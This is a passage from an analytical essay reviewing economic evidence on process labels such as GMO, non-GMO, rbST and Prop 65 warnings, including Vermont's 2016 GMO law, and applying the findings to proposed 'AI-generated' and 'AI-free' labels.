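The stigma also appeared with wine. US disclosure rules exempt alcoholic drinks, so some winemakers add a "non-GMO" label voluntarily. *Consumer responses to GMO-related labeling in wine markets* (2026) describes an online choice experiment, again with 1,306 participants. The "non-GMO" label did not make people more likely to buy a wine they saw first, but people who had seen a non-GMO wine were 8.5% less willing to buy an unlabelled one. A winemaker who pays for such a label might therefore gain only because it makes rival wines less appealing.

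The wine and produce experiments probably drew on the same survey. They had the same number of participants, and Yeh and Gómez also co-wrote Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), *The stigma impact of Non-GMO label on conventional unlabeled alcohol products*. If so, the two experiments are not independent evidence, but they allow a cleaner comparison, because the different results for wine and potatoes can't be due to different participants. Those results would fit the explanation that Yeh and colleagues gave if shoppers were less used to seeing the label on wine. In an earlier account of the wine experiment, *The impact of non-GMO labeling on consumer demand for wine*, Shen reported that the harm to unlabelled wine disappeared when people saw all three versions at once. Without a labelling mandate for wine, American shops are unlikely to offer that choice, since few winemakers would volunteer a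 "GMO" label.

Because "AI-free" labels are new, this evidence suggests they are more like the labels on milk and wine than those on apples. Certifying some novels as human-written could lower the value of uncertified novels, including those whose authors used no AI but didn't pay for a certificate.

### Dislike of the process itself

In *Consumer Response to 'Contains' and 'Free of' Labeling*, Liaukonyte, Streletskaya and colleagues (2013) measured in a laboratory how much 351 adults were willing to pay for foods made with various disputed ingredients and processes. Some foods carried a "contains" label and others a "free of" label. Some participants also read unfavourable information about the ingredient.

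A "contains" label lowered willingness to pay, but by less when people had also read about the ingredient's alleged problems. A "free of" label raised willingness to pay only when people had read that information. Harry Kaiser, a co-author, told Food Processing for its article *Consumers want more bad news on food packaging* that the smaller drop with the "contains" label had surprised the team.

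If people simply disliked the ingredient, bad news about it should have made them dislike it more. Liaukonyte, Streletskaya and Kaiser (2015), in *Noisy Information Signals and Endogenous Preferences for Labeled Attributes*, explained the puzzle as uncertainty. In their model, the average willingness to pay is

$$\mu - \frac{\lambda\rho^2}{2(1+\rho^2/\xi^2)}$$

where $\mu$ is what the product is really worth to the average buyer, $\rho^2$ is how much that worth varies between buyers, $\xi^2$ is how unreliable their information is, and $\lambda$ is their dislike of risk. Suppose $\mu$ is \$4 and $\lambda$ is 1. Without a label, buyers see little to disagree about, so let $\rho^2$ be 0.2 and $\xi^2$ be 4. They pay \$3.90 on average. A bare "contains X" label alerts them to something they might hate, which raises $\rho^2$ to 1, and the price falls to \$3.60. An explanation of X then cuts $\xi^2$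 from 4 to 1, and the price recovers to \$3.75, even if the explanation is unflattering. Buyers now know what they are dealing with.

The 2015 paper also separated people who bought mostly organic food, or often used health food stores, from conventional shoppers. The organic shoppers' valuations fell most when they saw a bare "contains" label, and the extra information reversed much of that drop. Conventional shoppers reacted most strongly to the label and the negative information together. Much of the organic shoppers' seemingly settled dislike of certain ingredients was therefore a guess that they were dangerous.

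A survey can also create the dislike it is supposed to measure. In Costanigro and Lusk's apple experiment, the control group would pay as much to avoid ethylene as the other groups would to avoid GMOs. Ripening fruit with ethylene was uncontroversial, so being asked about it may have been enough to make people suspicious. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* describes an experiment in which students said which of 64 foods they would buy. The labels appeared among photographs, prices, ingredients and nutrition facts. They made no difference to the students' choices, although the students had negative attitudes towards GMOs.

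Researchers often cite the stronger effect of "contains" labels as a sign of stigma. In the apple experiment, people would pay more than twice as much to avoid GMOs when the label was "contains" as when it was "does not contain". In the produce experiment, the GM label lowered willingness to buy by 23.7 percentage points, while the "not GM" label raised it by only 13.5. Yeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater influence of negative information. The gap could also arise without any overreaction to the GM label, simply because shoppers suspect that unlabelled fruit might be GM. Willingness to buy was 78.7% for "not GM" apples and 41.5% for GM apples. If shoppers thought an unlabelled apple had about a 36% chance of being GM, and their willingness to buy fell in proportion to that chance, it would be almost exactly the 65.2% that Yeh and colleagues found.

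### When the dislike is not a mistake

Kosher and halal labels are process labels, and they are far older than the debate over GMOs. Evidence that pork is safe is irrelevant to a shopper who avoids it because she keeps kosher. Other process labels appeal to secular values. Piracci, Boncinelli and Casini (2022), in *Wine consumers demand for social sustainability labeling*, offered 500 Italian consumers wine with a label certifying that the producer had treated workers fairly. The exploitation of migrant workers had become a major issue in Italy, and consumers would pay a considerable premium for the label, though it gave no information about the taste.

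People can object to AI in the same way. A reader may refuse a novel written by a language model because the developer trained the model on authors' books without asking them, because the reader wants human illustrators and translators to keep their jobs, or because of the electricity that data centres use. These objections don't involve misjudging the novel, so step 1 of the stigma argument, though true, is irrelevant to them.

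This objection is a good one, but it justifies less of the label's effect than it might seem to. Whether a product conflicts with someone's values depends on facts that the label may leave out. A reader who cares about consent would not object to a model trained only on licensed books, but an "AI-generated" label doesn't distinguish that model from others. People's values can also lead them to factual errors. Yeh and colleagues cite research in which shoppers judged fair-trade products to be lower in calories, although fair trade has nothing to do with calories.

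Leaving a label off can also make buyers suspicious of a harmless process. In 2012 ABC News reported that many American meat products contained "lean finely textured beef", which became known as "pink slime". Producers had not labelled it. Many shoppers felt deceived, and McDonald's, Taco Bell and Burger King banned the ingredient. According to CAST, the weekly profit of one producer, Beef Products Inc., fell from \$2.3 million to \$583,000.

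CAST's compromise would allow voluntary labels that are true and verifiable but require each one to state the current scientific consensus about the process. The statement would help shoppers who wrongly think GM potatoes are dangerous, and shoppers who object to GM crops for other reasons could ignore it.

### A test for stigma

An experiment can separate stigma from informed preference by giving buyers the facts and seeing how much of the label's effect survives. It needs four groups, assigned at random, who bid real money for the same app in a random-price auction. Two groups see an "AI-generated answers" label and two don't. One group of each kind also sees how many dangerous errors the app made in an independent test, and the labelled group with the test result reads a fair account of how the developer built the system. The bids might come out like this:

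| | No label | "AI-generated answers" |
|---|---|---|
| No test result | \$10 | \$6 |
| Test result | \$11 | \$9 |

The label lowers bids for the app by \$4 when buyers have to guess what it implies, but by only \$2 when they have seen the test result. The remaining \$2 reflects informed preference, and the other \$2 was stigma. The experiment needs an unlabelled group that sees the test result because a good result raises bids for any app. Without that group, an experimenter would compare \$9 for the labelled app with the result to \$10 for the unlabelled app without it, and would conclude that informed buyers barely minded AI.

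The 2015 experiment by Liaukonyte and colleagues comes closest to this test. By the same reasoning, most of the organic shoppers' reaction was stigma. The conventional shoppers' results are harder to interpret because the information they read was negative, and a one-sided account can create a new mistake as easily as it corrects an old one. The test works only if the account is fair and buyers believe it. A developer's assurance that its system is safe might change few bids, even if true.

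## The view that mandates add little and voluntary absence labels are enough

Critics who fear stigma assume that shoppers notice a compulsory label and misread it, but other critics doubt that most shoppers notice it. These doubters argue that shoppers soon stop noticing a mandated label, and that the minority who care about a process can look for an absence label, which says the process wasn't used. They expect sellers who avoid the process to pay for that label themselves because it brings them customers.

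### Why buyers stop reading

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, found several hundred laws in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois that require one party to a deal to inform the other. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) they listed rules for mortgages, surgery, dog breeders, art dealers and schools for traffic offenders. They argued that such rules usually fail because they depend on too many people. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, sellers must report them properly, and buyers must read, understand and use them.

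Suppose a notice changes a buyer's decision only if six independent steps all succeed. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the notice changes the decisions of $0.8^6$, or about 26%, of buyers. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the figure is about 74%.

Disclosures often fail because people don't read them. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, mentions that a 99-cent iTunes download comes with 15,000 words of terms. They take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so a sensible customer skips them. Short notices also add up. The Cato Institute's *De-Sludging California's Prop 65* lists compulsory notices on leases, travel tickets, store return policies and parking stubs, and someone willing to read any one of these would still not read them all.

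Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to the standard notice that a lawmaker writes for everyone, though they don't deny that information can help people decide. They offer no single replacement for the notice. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replied that the two professors overreach and pass over many mandates that seem to work. Bubb, in *TMI?*, concluded that the best design for disclosure is still an open question.

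The replies are stronger for labels than for contracts. Loan terms and consent forms are long documents about hard decisions, whereas "AI-generated" takes a second to read. Chile's cereal warnings were nearly as short, and shoppers acted on them. A short label could still fail if there are too many others like it, which California's warnings have been testing since the 1980s.

### California's Proposition 65

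California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before they knowingly expose anyone to a chemical on the state's list of causes of cancer or reproductive harm, according to OEHHA, the state agency that keeps the list. Private groups do much of the enforcement by taking legal action against businesses, and they keep a quarter of the penalties, according to an opinion column in the Orange County Register. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported a record 829 settlements in 2018 worth \$35 million, an average of about \$42,000. It also found that no public agency checks how many warnings businesses post.

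These incentives produce what lawyers call over-warning. Suppose a company doubts that its product needs a warning, and its lawyer puts the chance of a claim at 5%. If a settlement costs \$42,000, leaving the warning off costs about \$2,100 on average, plus legal fees. Adding a line to a box that is already being printed costs almost nothing. The warning might scare off some customers, but presumably fewer as rivals add their own. According to Kelley Drye's *The Prop 65 Annual Conference* (2023), a law firm's account, warnings appear throughout grocery aisles, in parking garages and hotels, and on restaurant menus, and shoppers filter them out as "white noise".

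The EU's AI Act creates a similar imbalance. A company unsure whether a picture counts as a deepfake risks a large fine if it omits a required label, but much less if it adds an unnecessary one.

The warnings also don't state how large the risk is. The journalist Lauren Kirchner quotes a 2016 paper from Harvard's Kennedy School that criticizes the system for not separating "wolves" from "puppies", meaning large risks from small ones. If 95 of 100 products on a shelf carry a warning, including all 5 dangerous ones, seeing the warning on a product raises the chance that it is dangerous from 5% to only 5.3%.

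There is little evidence that the warnings have improved health. The study in the Cato Institute's *Too Much Questionable Information* found little or no sign that the law had changed California's cancer rates, but this is a weak test because cancers can take decades to develop and have many causes. A state-funded 2015 study from the University of California, Davis is better evidence. It found only "anecdotal evidence" that the warnings informed the public, according to the Orange County Register column. Some warnings may misinform people. Federal courts have found those for acrylamide and titanium dioxide misleading, according to *OEHHA's Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*, by the law firm Steptoe.

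The best evidence in the law's favor comes from manufacturers. The Spokesman-Review reported in 2025 on a study in which many of the participating manufacturers said they had removed harmful ingredients from all their products, including those sold outside California. Companies have some reason to exaggerate their good conduct to researchers, but the finding is consistent with evidence from Chile, where new recipes helped shoppers who never looked at a label. It suggests that a warning nobody reads can still do some good if manufacturers can drop it by removing the hazard.

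### How much a common label conveys

In information theory, observing an event that had probability $p$ conveys $-\log_2 p$ bits. The result of a fair coin toss conveys one bit, and an event that was nearly certain conveys almost none. The table applies this formula to a disclosure label that every seller who uses the process puts on the product.

| Share of products with the label | Bits from seeing the label | Bits from seeing no label | Average bits per product |
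|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.32 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

When 95% of products carry a label, seeing it conveys about 0.07 bits of information, while finding a product without it conveys about 4.3, nearly sixty times as much. So the more common a process becomes, the more sense it makes to label the products made without it. Runge and Jackson (2000) made this argument about food, without the mathematics, in *Negative Labeling of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)*. They thought GM ingredients were already so common that "contains GMOs" would tell shoppers very little. If 95% of new computer games one day involve AI somewhere in their making, the same will be true of "made with AI".

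This calculation alone doesn't favor absence labels, because if every seller obeys a disclosure rule, a missing "contains" label conveys the same information as a "does not contain" label. In practice, though, people seldom notice what isn't there, and a label can be missing for other reasons. Suppose 950 of 1,000 products use the process, and a tenth of those lack the label because of an exemption, a mistake or fraud. Then 145 products would be unlabelled, but only 50 of them would be free of the process. A buyer who trusted the missing label would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

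Bits also measure how surprising a label is, regardless of its importance. An "AI-free" label on one of the few apps built without AI might convey 4.3 bits about how the developer built it and nothing about whether its answers are dangerous.

### "Contains" against "does not contain"

Milk was an early success for absence labels. Land O'Lakes, a dairy cooperative in Minnesota, at first saw no need to label milk from cows that had not received the growth hormone rbST, but it changed its mind within months. By 1999 the labelled milk made up 18% of its fluid milk sales, according to Runge and Jackson. Runge had advised the cooperative's board until that year. The carton also stated the federal government's finding that milk from treated cows is safe, much as CAST later recommended.

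Voluntary milk labels still needed government rules. Federal guidance suggested "from cows not treated with rBST" instead of "BST-free", which would be false because all milk contains the natural hormone. Nevada, Illinois and Texas barred the labels altogether. Runge and Jackson's main conclusion was that absence labels need a uniform standard.

Whether a voluntary label is enough depends on how many buyers care and how much labelling costs. The agricultural economists John Crespi and Stéphan Marette modelled the choice between voluntary and mandatory labels in *"Does Contain" vs. "Does Not Contain"* (2003), with some shoppers averse to GM food and the rest indifferent. In *Some Economic Implications of Public Labeling* (2003), they concluded from this model that voluntary labelling is probably enough where the ratio of averse to indifferent shoppers is low, and that a mandatory label on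 GM goods may well increase welfare where the ratio is high. They add that a mandate costs more to run because the regulator has to monitor every producer.

A simplified example with made-up costs shows why the ratio matters. A thousand shoppers each buy one packet of a food. The averse ones buy the GM-free version and the rest buy the GM version. Labelling a packet and keeping the supporting records costs 10 cents, and monitoring every producer under a mandate adds 2 cents per packet sold.

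| Averse shoppers out of 1,000 | Cost of a voluntary "does not contain" label | Cost of a mandatory "contains" label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | \$5 | \$115 |
| 600 | \$60 | \$60 |
| 900 | \$90 | \$30 |

Labeling the smaller group is cheaper, except that monitoring costs move the break-even point from 500 averse shoppers to 600. Sometimes neither label is worth having. If 50 shoppers would each pay only 5 cents to avoid GM food, even the \$5 scheme costs twice what it is worth to them.

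Crespi and Marette's model takes people's aversion as given, whether it comes from their values or from someone having "duped" them. This simplifies the mathematics, but a campaign that frightened enough shoppers would then make a mandate look efficient. Anyone who accepts the stigma argument will want to know why people are averse before counting their aversion in favor of a mandate.

Huffman, Rousu and colleagues (2002), in *Should the United States Regulate Mandatory Labeling for Genetically Modified Foods?*, reached the stronger conclusion that voluntary labels are better than a mandate however many shoppers want to avoid GM food. In their model, a mandate makes every seller pay for a test. Suppose GM-free food costs 20 cents more to produce, a test costs 10 cents, and shoppers would pay between nothing and \$1 extra to avoid GM food, spread evenly across that range. With voluntary labels,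 only GM-free sellers test, so their food costs 30 cents more and 70% of shoppers buy it. With a mandate, GM food costs 10 cents more than before, so the gap narrows to 20 cents and 80% buy GM-free. The original 70% pay the same either way. The other 30% are worse off under the mandate, and the loss averages 2.5 cents across all shoppers. Huffman and colleagues suggest that environmental groups favor mandates because more people end up avoiding GM food.

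The result depends on everyone having to test. Huffman and colleagues show that if sellers may print "contains GM" without a test, only those who want to avoid the label pay for testing, and a mandate does as well as a voluntary label. AI seems closer to this case, since a games studio doesn't need a test to know whether it used an image generator. The usual cost argument against mandates is therefore weaker for AI than for food. Kirchhoff and Zago (2001) assumed that the government pays for tests under a mandate, and found that mandates suit countries with more GM-averse shoppers.

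Voluntary labels can replace a mandate only if buyers draw the right conclusion when a packet has no label. Huffman and colleagues tested this with 142 adults in Iowa and Minnesota, who bid on vegetable oil, tortilla chips and potatoes in random-price auctions. One group of 86 bid on plain packets, which had no label about genetic engineering, and on packets labelled as made with it. They bid 11, 8 and 8 cents less for the labelled oil, chips and potatoes, respectively. The other 56 bid on plain packets and on packets labelled as made without genetic engineering, and they bid 4, 7 and 9 cents less for the plain ones.

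The two labels produced similar gaps for chips and potatoes, which suggests that people can work out which food is GM from either one. (The oil is a poor comparison because one group saw soybean oil and the other canola.) But every participant had just read statements about GM food from biotechnology companies and from Greenpeace, so they knew far better than an ordinary shopper what a plain packet might contain. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a real difference. Kim, Kim and Arora did find a difference in the Marketing Science Institute's *The Perils of GMO Labeling*. Mandatory "contains GMO" labels shifted demand more than voluntary "no GMO" labels did, and GMO labels had the strongest effect on people who had no prior objection to GMOs. That weakens the claim that the two labels have the same effect, though it also gives defenders of voluntary labels another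 argument, because their label alarms fewer people.

### Who pays, and whom absence labels miss

Economists argue that the people who benefit from a label should pay for it through the product's price, even though it seems unfair to make a farmer or a novelist who has changed nothing pay to say so. Crespi and Marette note that vegetarians care little about inspection seals on meat, so there is a case against taxing them to fund the seals.

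Voluntary labels work only if buyers will pay enough to cover their cost. Crespi and Marette cite a survey in which 53% of French consumers would pay extra for ethical production, but no more than 5% extra. Huffman and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping crops separate from field to shop in Canada cost 13 to 15%. The two figures come from different products and countries, but sellers would not offer a label with a similar gap between premium and cost. Defenders of voluntary labels can argue that such a label shouldn't exist, since buyers value it at less than it costs.

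Voluntary labeling can fail when a large part of the cost is fixed. Bonroy and Constantatos (2014) explain in *On the Economics of Labels* that a seller cannot capture everything a new label is worth to buyers. If certification costs \$100,000 and would bring the seller \$80,000 and buyers another \$50,000, no seller will pay for it, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. A mandate can fix this by shifting part of the cost to the rival product, which works like taxing that product and subsidizing the labeled one. If it shifts too much, it drives the rival off the market. Bonroy and Constantatos cite an argument that Europe's GM rules did this and so removed the choice they were meant to protect.

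Deception is a harder problem for this view. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a human counsellor won't look for a "human" label, and a certificate on genuine videos doesn't help a viewer who has no idea that the one on the screen is fake. Criminals will ignore a mandate, but it does reach ordinary companies that would profit from not disclosing their use of AI. Voluntary labels are therefore no substitute for a mandate where people are being deceived.

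Absence labels can also be false. IATP, an American farm-policy institute, republished a newspaper investigation in which a laboratory tested 20 foods labelled "non-GMO" or similar and found evidence of modified genetic material in 11. Some of this may have been accidental mixing rather than fraud. Bonroy and Constantatos describe random inspections, with fines for cheating, as a cheaper remedy than certifying every seller. If cheating gains a company \$5,000 and the fine is \$100,000, inspecting slightly more than 5% of companies is enough to deter it, as long as inspectors can recognize cheating.

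Finally, an absence label does little for a buyer who has never heard of the process. Defenders reply that such a buyer would ignore a compulsory notice too, and they can cite Vermont's GMO mandate. *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (Chicago Booth Review, 2022) reports that researchers found the mandate had no detectable effect on demand beyond that of existing non-GMO labels. But shoppers overlook voluntary labels as well. In a French survey that Crespi and Marette cite, only 43% of consumers recognized Label Rouge, a long-established quality mark, and 18% recognized the national organic label. Missing a label matters little if the label concerns only taste or principle. Crespi and Marette observe that where health is at stake, governments often set a minimum safety standard instead, which removes the worst products from sale and so protects even people who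 read no labels.

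## What GMO labels did to sales and attitudes

Lusk conceded that an experiment probably can't reproduce a real labelling law, but on 1 July 2016 Vermont became the only US state ever to make food companies label GM ingredients. The three views of labels lead to different predictions about what happened there. If compulsory labels make people suspicious, opposition to GM food should have risen and sales of labelled food should have fallen. If most shoppers ignore labels, and the few who care already look for a non-GMO seal, almost nothing should have changed. Supporters of labels expect shoppers to use the information, and some also expect openness to make people trust the food more.

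Vermont's law was a messy test of GMO labelling. It covered packaged food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight, and a manufacturer could owe \$1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. It lasted four weeks, until President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) describes an uneven rollout. Shops had six months to sell off old stock, and nobody could sue a manufacturer for the first year. Some companies stopped shipping to Vermont, and one supermarket chain stood to lose more than 3,000 products. The biggest brands found it simplest to label nationwide. Campbell's announced this in January 2016, and General Mills, Kellogg's and others followed in March. From about April, shoppers in states such as Maine and Oregon could therefore see the same labels as shoppers in Vermont.

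### Difference-in-differences

The Vermont studies rely on a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Vermont's shops sell 1,000 cans of labelled soup in June and 880 in July. The law might explain the drop, but so might hot weather. In Oregon, which has no such law, sales go from 2,000 cans to 1,800. Sales fell by 12% in Vermont and 10% in Oregon, so the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 2 percentage points. In general,

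$$\text{effect} = (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

where $V$ is the place with the law and $C$ is the comparison place. Permanent differences between the two, such as Oregon's larger population, drop out of the calculation.

The method assumes that without the law Vermont would have changed by as much as the comparison place did. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two places followed similar trends before the law. Even if they did, the estimate will be wrong if something else, such as a local campaign against GM food, affected only one of them at the same time as the law.

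### Did the labels calm people down?

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) reported in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* that labelling cut opposition to GM food in Vermont by 19%. They combined 7,871 responses from five rounds of surveys, three before the labels and two after. Answers ran from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (most opposed or concerned).

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
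|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.741 | 3.188 | 0.553 |
| March 2015 | 3.775 | 3.335 | 0.440 |
| March 2016 | 4.012 | 3.162 | 0.850 |
| November 2016 | 3.474 | 3.360 | 0.114 |
| March 2017 | 3.715 | 3.188 | 0.527 |

With the rounds pooled, Vermont's average score fell from 3.854 to 3.617, while the rest of the country's rose from 3.229 to 3.273. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a fall of 0.28 points, about 7% of what Vermont's score would otherwise have been.

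The 19% comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared. The model assumes it would have kept rising, which increases the estimated fall to 0.594 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk got 19% by dividing this fall by the predicted score after labelling, 3.077. Dividing it by the score the model predicts without labels, 3.671, gives 16%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on whether the jump in March 2016 was part of a lasting trend or a temporary peak.

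The labels' apparent effect seems to have peaked and then faded. By March 2017, Vermont's score was almost back to its March 2014 level, and the national score was the same in both months. Between those two surveys alone, the apparent effect is 0.026 points, which is practically nothing. Opposition rebounded between November 2016 and March 2017, although many packets still carried the label.

The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed the use of GMOs in the food supply. People elsewhere filled in an online form about how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard in what they would eat over the next two weeks. Difference-in-differences removes any constant gap between the two questions, but it can't correct for answers that change for different reasons. For example, a Vermonter who opposed GMOs mainly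 because companies hid them might become less opposed once the labels appeared. The national question, which was only about health, would barely register that kind of change.

A campaign could have produced the peak. Kolodinsky and Lusk thought Vermont had no campaign, because lawmakers passed the law without a referendum and so nobody needed to sway voters. They also found that Vermonters were no more likely to have sought or seen information about GM food after the labels appeared than before. But Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, interviewed two leaders of Vermont Right to Know GMOs, a coalition of farming and consumer groups, who described a series of major campaigns after the law passed, mostly face to face at local venues. The coalition says it engaged more than 10,000 people, in a state of about 620,000. The state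 government also ran information campaigns and asked for public comments while it drafted the detailed rules.

Adalja and colleagues have the better evidence on this point. Kolodinsky and Lusk's question about information compares the periods before and after the labels, so it would miss a campaign that had kept Vermonters well informed throughout. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since a state can have plenty of local activism without any referendum advertising. If activists had stirred up concern by March 2016 and then largely stopped once they had won, opposition would have dropped even if nobody had read a label. This explanation doesn't fit the timing perfectly, because Vermonters' Google searches for "GMO" peaked in July, four months after opposition peaked.

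Colorado and Oregon are a useful comparison because their voters rejected compulsory labels in November 2014, heavily in Colorado and narrowly in Oregon, so shoppers there saw no mandated labels for most of the next 18 months. In *Do Labels Make A Difference*, a master's thesis that Kolodinsky supervised, Pazuniak (2018) found that support for GMOs rose in both states after the votes while it fell in the rest of the country. Pazuniak concluded that even the idea of transparency eases opposition. It seems at least as likely that people calm down when a heated campaign ends, whoever wins. Opposition fell further in Vermont than in Colorado and Oregon, which could be an effect of the labels, but the "before" period for Vermont included the March 2016 peak, which may exaggerate the drop.

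So the evidence that labels reassured people is weak. The data are much stronger evidence against Sunstein's prediction that a compulsory label would alarm people, because none of these comparisons shows opposition rising after the labels appeared, however one handles the peak. But the data cover only the first nine months in one small state where people had already argued about GMOs for years.

### What shoppers bought

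*GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023) uses sales records for breakfast cereal, which often contains GM ingredients from corn and sugar beet. The 2021 working paper covers 10,456 grocery stores from 2012 to 2017, along with the dates on which cereals received the seal of the Non-GMO Project, the leading private certificate. To identify GM cereals that had certainly been labelled, it follows General Mills, Kellogg's and Post, which together sell over 87% of American cereal.

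Adalja and colleagues compared Vermont with five Maine counties, weighted so that together they matched Vermont's trends in cereal sales, prices and product range before the debate there took off. They used this method, called a synthetic control, because the two states' shoppers differ and a comparison with all of Maine could have been misleading. Maine had passed its own labelling law on the condition that nearby states did the same, but it never took effect.

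One study found no change in sales of GM or non-GMO cereal when Vermont's GMO labeling law came into force. Over the six months from July 2016, the GM cereals' share of Vermont's market rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to the synthetic control, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The result was similar with a start date of April, the earliest month in which labels could have reached the shelves.

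Sales had moved earlier. Certified non-GMO cereals had 3.4% of Vermont's cereal market before the state's House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2013, and averaged 6.8% over the next three years. In the synthetic control, their share rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. The difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of 1.55 percentage points, and GM cereals lost about as much. This estimate assumes that, without the debate, the non-GMO share would have risen by the same number of points in both markets. But the share roughly doubled in both, so if it would instead have grown in the same proportion, the debate had almost no effect.

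The working paper avoids this problem by also comparing stores of one chain that operates in both states. Their non-GMO shares were nearly equal at the start, 3.8% in Vermont and 3.9% in Maine. The share in the Vermont stores then rose about half a percentage point more than in the Maine stores, which is a real effect but a third of the size of the main estimate.

The debate seems to have helped sales of non-GMO products in other states too. Companies launched 55 non-GMO cereals in American stores between 2013 and mid-2016, and these sold better in states and months with more Google searches for "GMO". Adalja and colleagues estimate that differences in awareness explain 36% of the new cereals' sales. This figure may be too high, because searches partly reflect how much people in a state already cared about GMOs. In months when legislators or voters were deciding on a labelling law, 17 new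 non-GMO cereals had an average market share of 0.65%, compared with the 0.46% the model predicts for those months without a pending decision. Their share was higher than predicted whether or not the law passed.

The non-GMO seal gained some of its customers because of the fight over a compulsory label, so the cereal result is limited evidence that voluntary labels are enough. Fewer shoppers might have looked for the seal in a country that had never debated a mandate.

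Fan, Stevens and Thomas (2022), in *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling*, found that sales of labelled soup in Vermont fell by 5.9% relative to Oregon and Washington during the month when the law was in force. Sales of products with a non-GMO label rose by 2.5%, and sales of organic products, which are not allowed to contain GM ingredients, rose by 1.7%. Their 2020 conference paper identifies the soup as Campbell's, which they chose because they could be fairly sure that the cans carried the label. They had also tried M&M's and a brand of cookies, but sales of those hadn't moved in step across the three states beforehand.

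The estimated fall in soup sales depends heavily on the method. It was 5.4% in the 2020 version, but only 3.2% when Thomas and colleagues replaced Oregon and Washington with a synthetic control. The soup's price had also risen 4.9% in Vermont relative to the other two states, for reasons that may be unrelated to the label. The 5.4% estimate adjusts for price, and without that adjustment the fall was more than 8%.

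What happened to sales after the law ended is even less certain. The 2020 version followed soup sales until mid-September 2016 and found them still 4.5% below their starting level. The published version reports a 6% increase after repeal and interprets it as a sign that people had warmed to GM food. *The Food Label Effect*, an article about Stevens's work in the University of Wisconsin magazine *Grow*, says this increase covers the period to the end of 2017. Many things can change soup sales over 17 months, so the increase is weak evidence about attitudes.

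Pazuniak's thesis also includes a sales study of 91 cereals, juices and apple sauces in Vermont and Oregon over the same ten summer weeks in 2015 and 2016. It found no significant change in prices or units sold, but it was imprecise. For GM products in Vermont, the estimated change was a fall of about 12 units a week from an average of 256, or 4.5%. The margin of error runs from a 24% fall to a 15% rise, so the study could easily have missed a drop as big as the one in soup.

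### Why the sales studies disagree

| Study | Products | Comparison | Period with the law | Labelled products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adalja and colleagues | Breakfast cereal | Counties in Maine | Six months from July 2016 | No change detected |
| Fan and colleagues | Campbell's soup | Oregon and Washington | July 2016 | Down 5.9% |
| Pazuniak | Cereal, juice, apple sauce | Oregon | Ten weeks from July 2016 | No change detected |

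The studies covered different periods, which could explain most of the conflict. GM cereals from the three big companies have about 80% of the market, so a 5.9% fall in their sales that lasted six months would reduce their share by nearly 5 percentage points, which would probably have shown up in the cereal study. If sales fell by 5.9% in July and then recovered, the average loss over six months would be less than one point, well within the margin of error. Both results would then be right, and shoppers would have reacted for only a few weeks, while the law was in the news.

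The results may also depend on which product was studied. Cereal buyers who wanted to avoid GMOs had an easy alternative by the time the law took effect. Kellogg's had converted its whole Kashi range to non-GMO ingredients, and in January 2016 the number of non-GMO cereals in the average store jumped by almost 30%. Anyone likely to switch because of a label may already have done so. Soup buyers may have had fewer certified products to switch to, but none of the studies measured this.

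None of the three studies measures the full effect of a label, because the big brands had put the same label on the same products in the comparison states. If shoppers in Oregon also bought less soup because of the label, subtracting Oregon's change hides that part of the effect. If the label had hurt sales equally in every state in the spring of 2016, these comparisons would show no effect. The studies measure only the effect of living in a state where the label was news. Grow's article also describes the result as an effect of "salience", meaning how much something stands out to people.

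Other evidence suggests that any hidden effect was small. Adalja and colleagues describe the 2016 label as inconspicuous, and the companies didn't publicise it, so few people outside Vermont knew about it. Even in Vermont, only about a third of respondents in one survey remembered seeing it, according to Thomas and colleagues. Slightly over half of that third used it to act on beliefs they already held. About 4% of all respondents said it had changed their preferences and purchases. If that 4% had all stopped buying labelled soup, sales would have dropped by about as much as the soup study found.

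The Vermont evidence mostly supports the view that people don't read labels, but it also partly supports critics who fear that labels stigmatize GM food. In national household data, people who said they were very concerned about GMOs were already less likely to buy Campbell's soup, so the drop in July probably came mostly from people who had been less worried. The drop was small and brief, however, and food companies had spent millions of dollars to prevent it.

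### Surveys and purchases

Surveys suggested that labelling would badly hurt sales of GM food. Adalja and colleagues summarise hundreds of earlier studies, mostly surveys and laboratory experiments, in which people were willing to pay on average over 40% more for non-GMO food than for the GM version. Thomas and colleagues cite a lower average, 26%, from one review. According to Stone, the choice experiments by Kim, Kim and Arora also predicted that makers of GM food would "inevitably lose market share" under compulsory labels.

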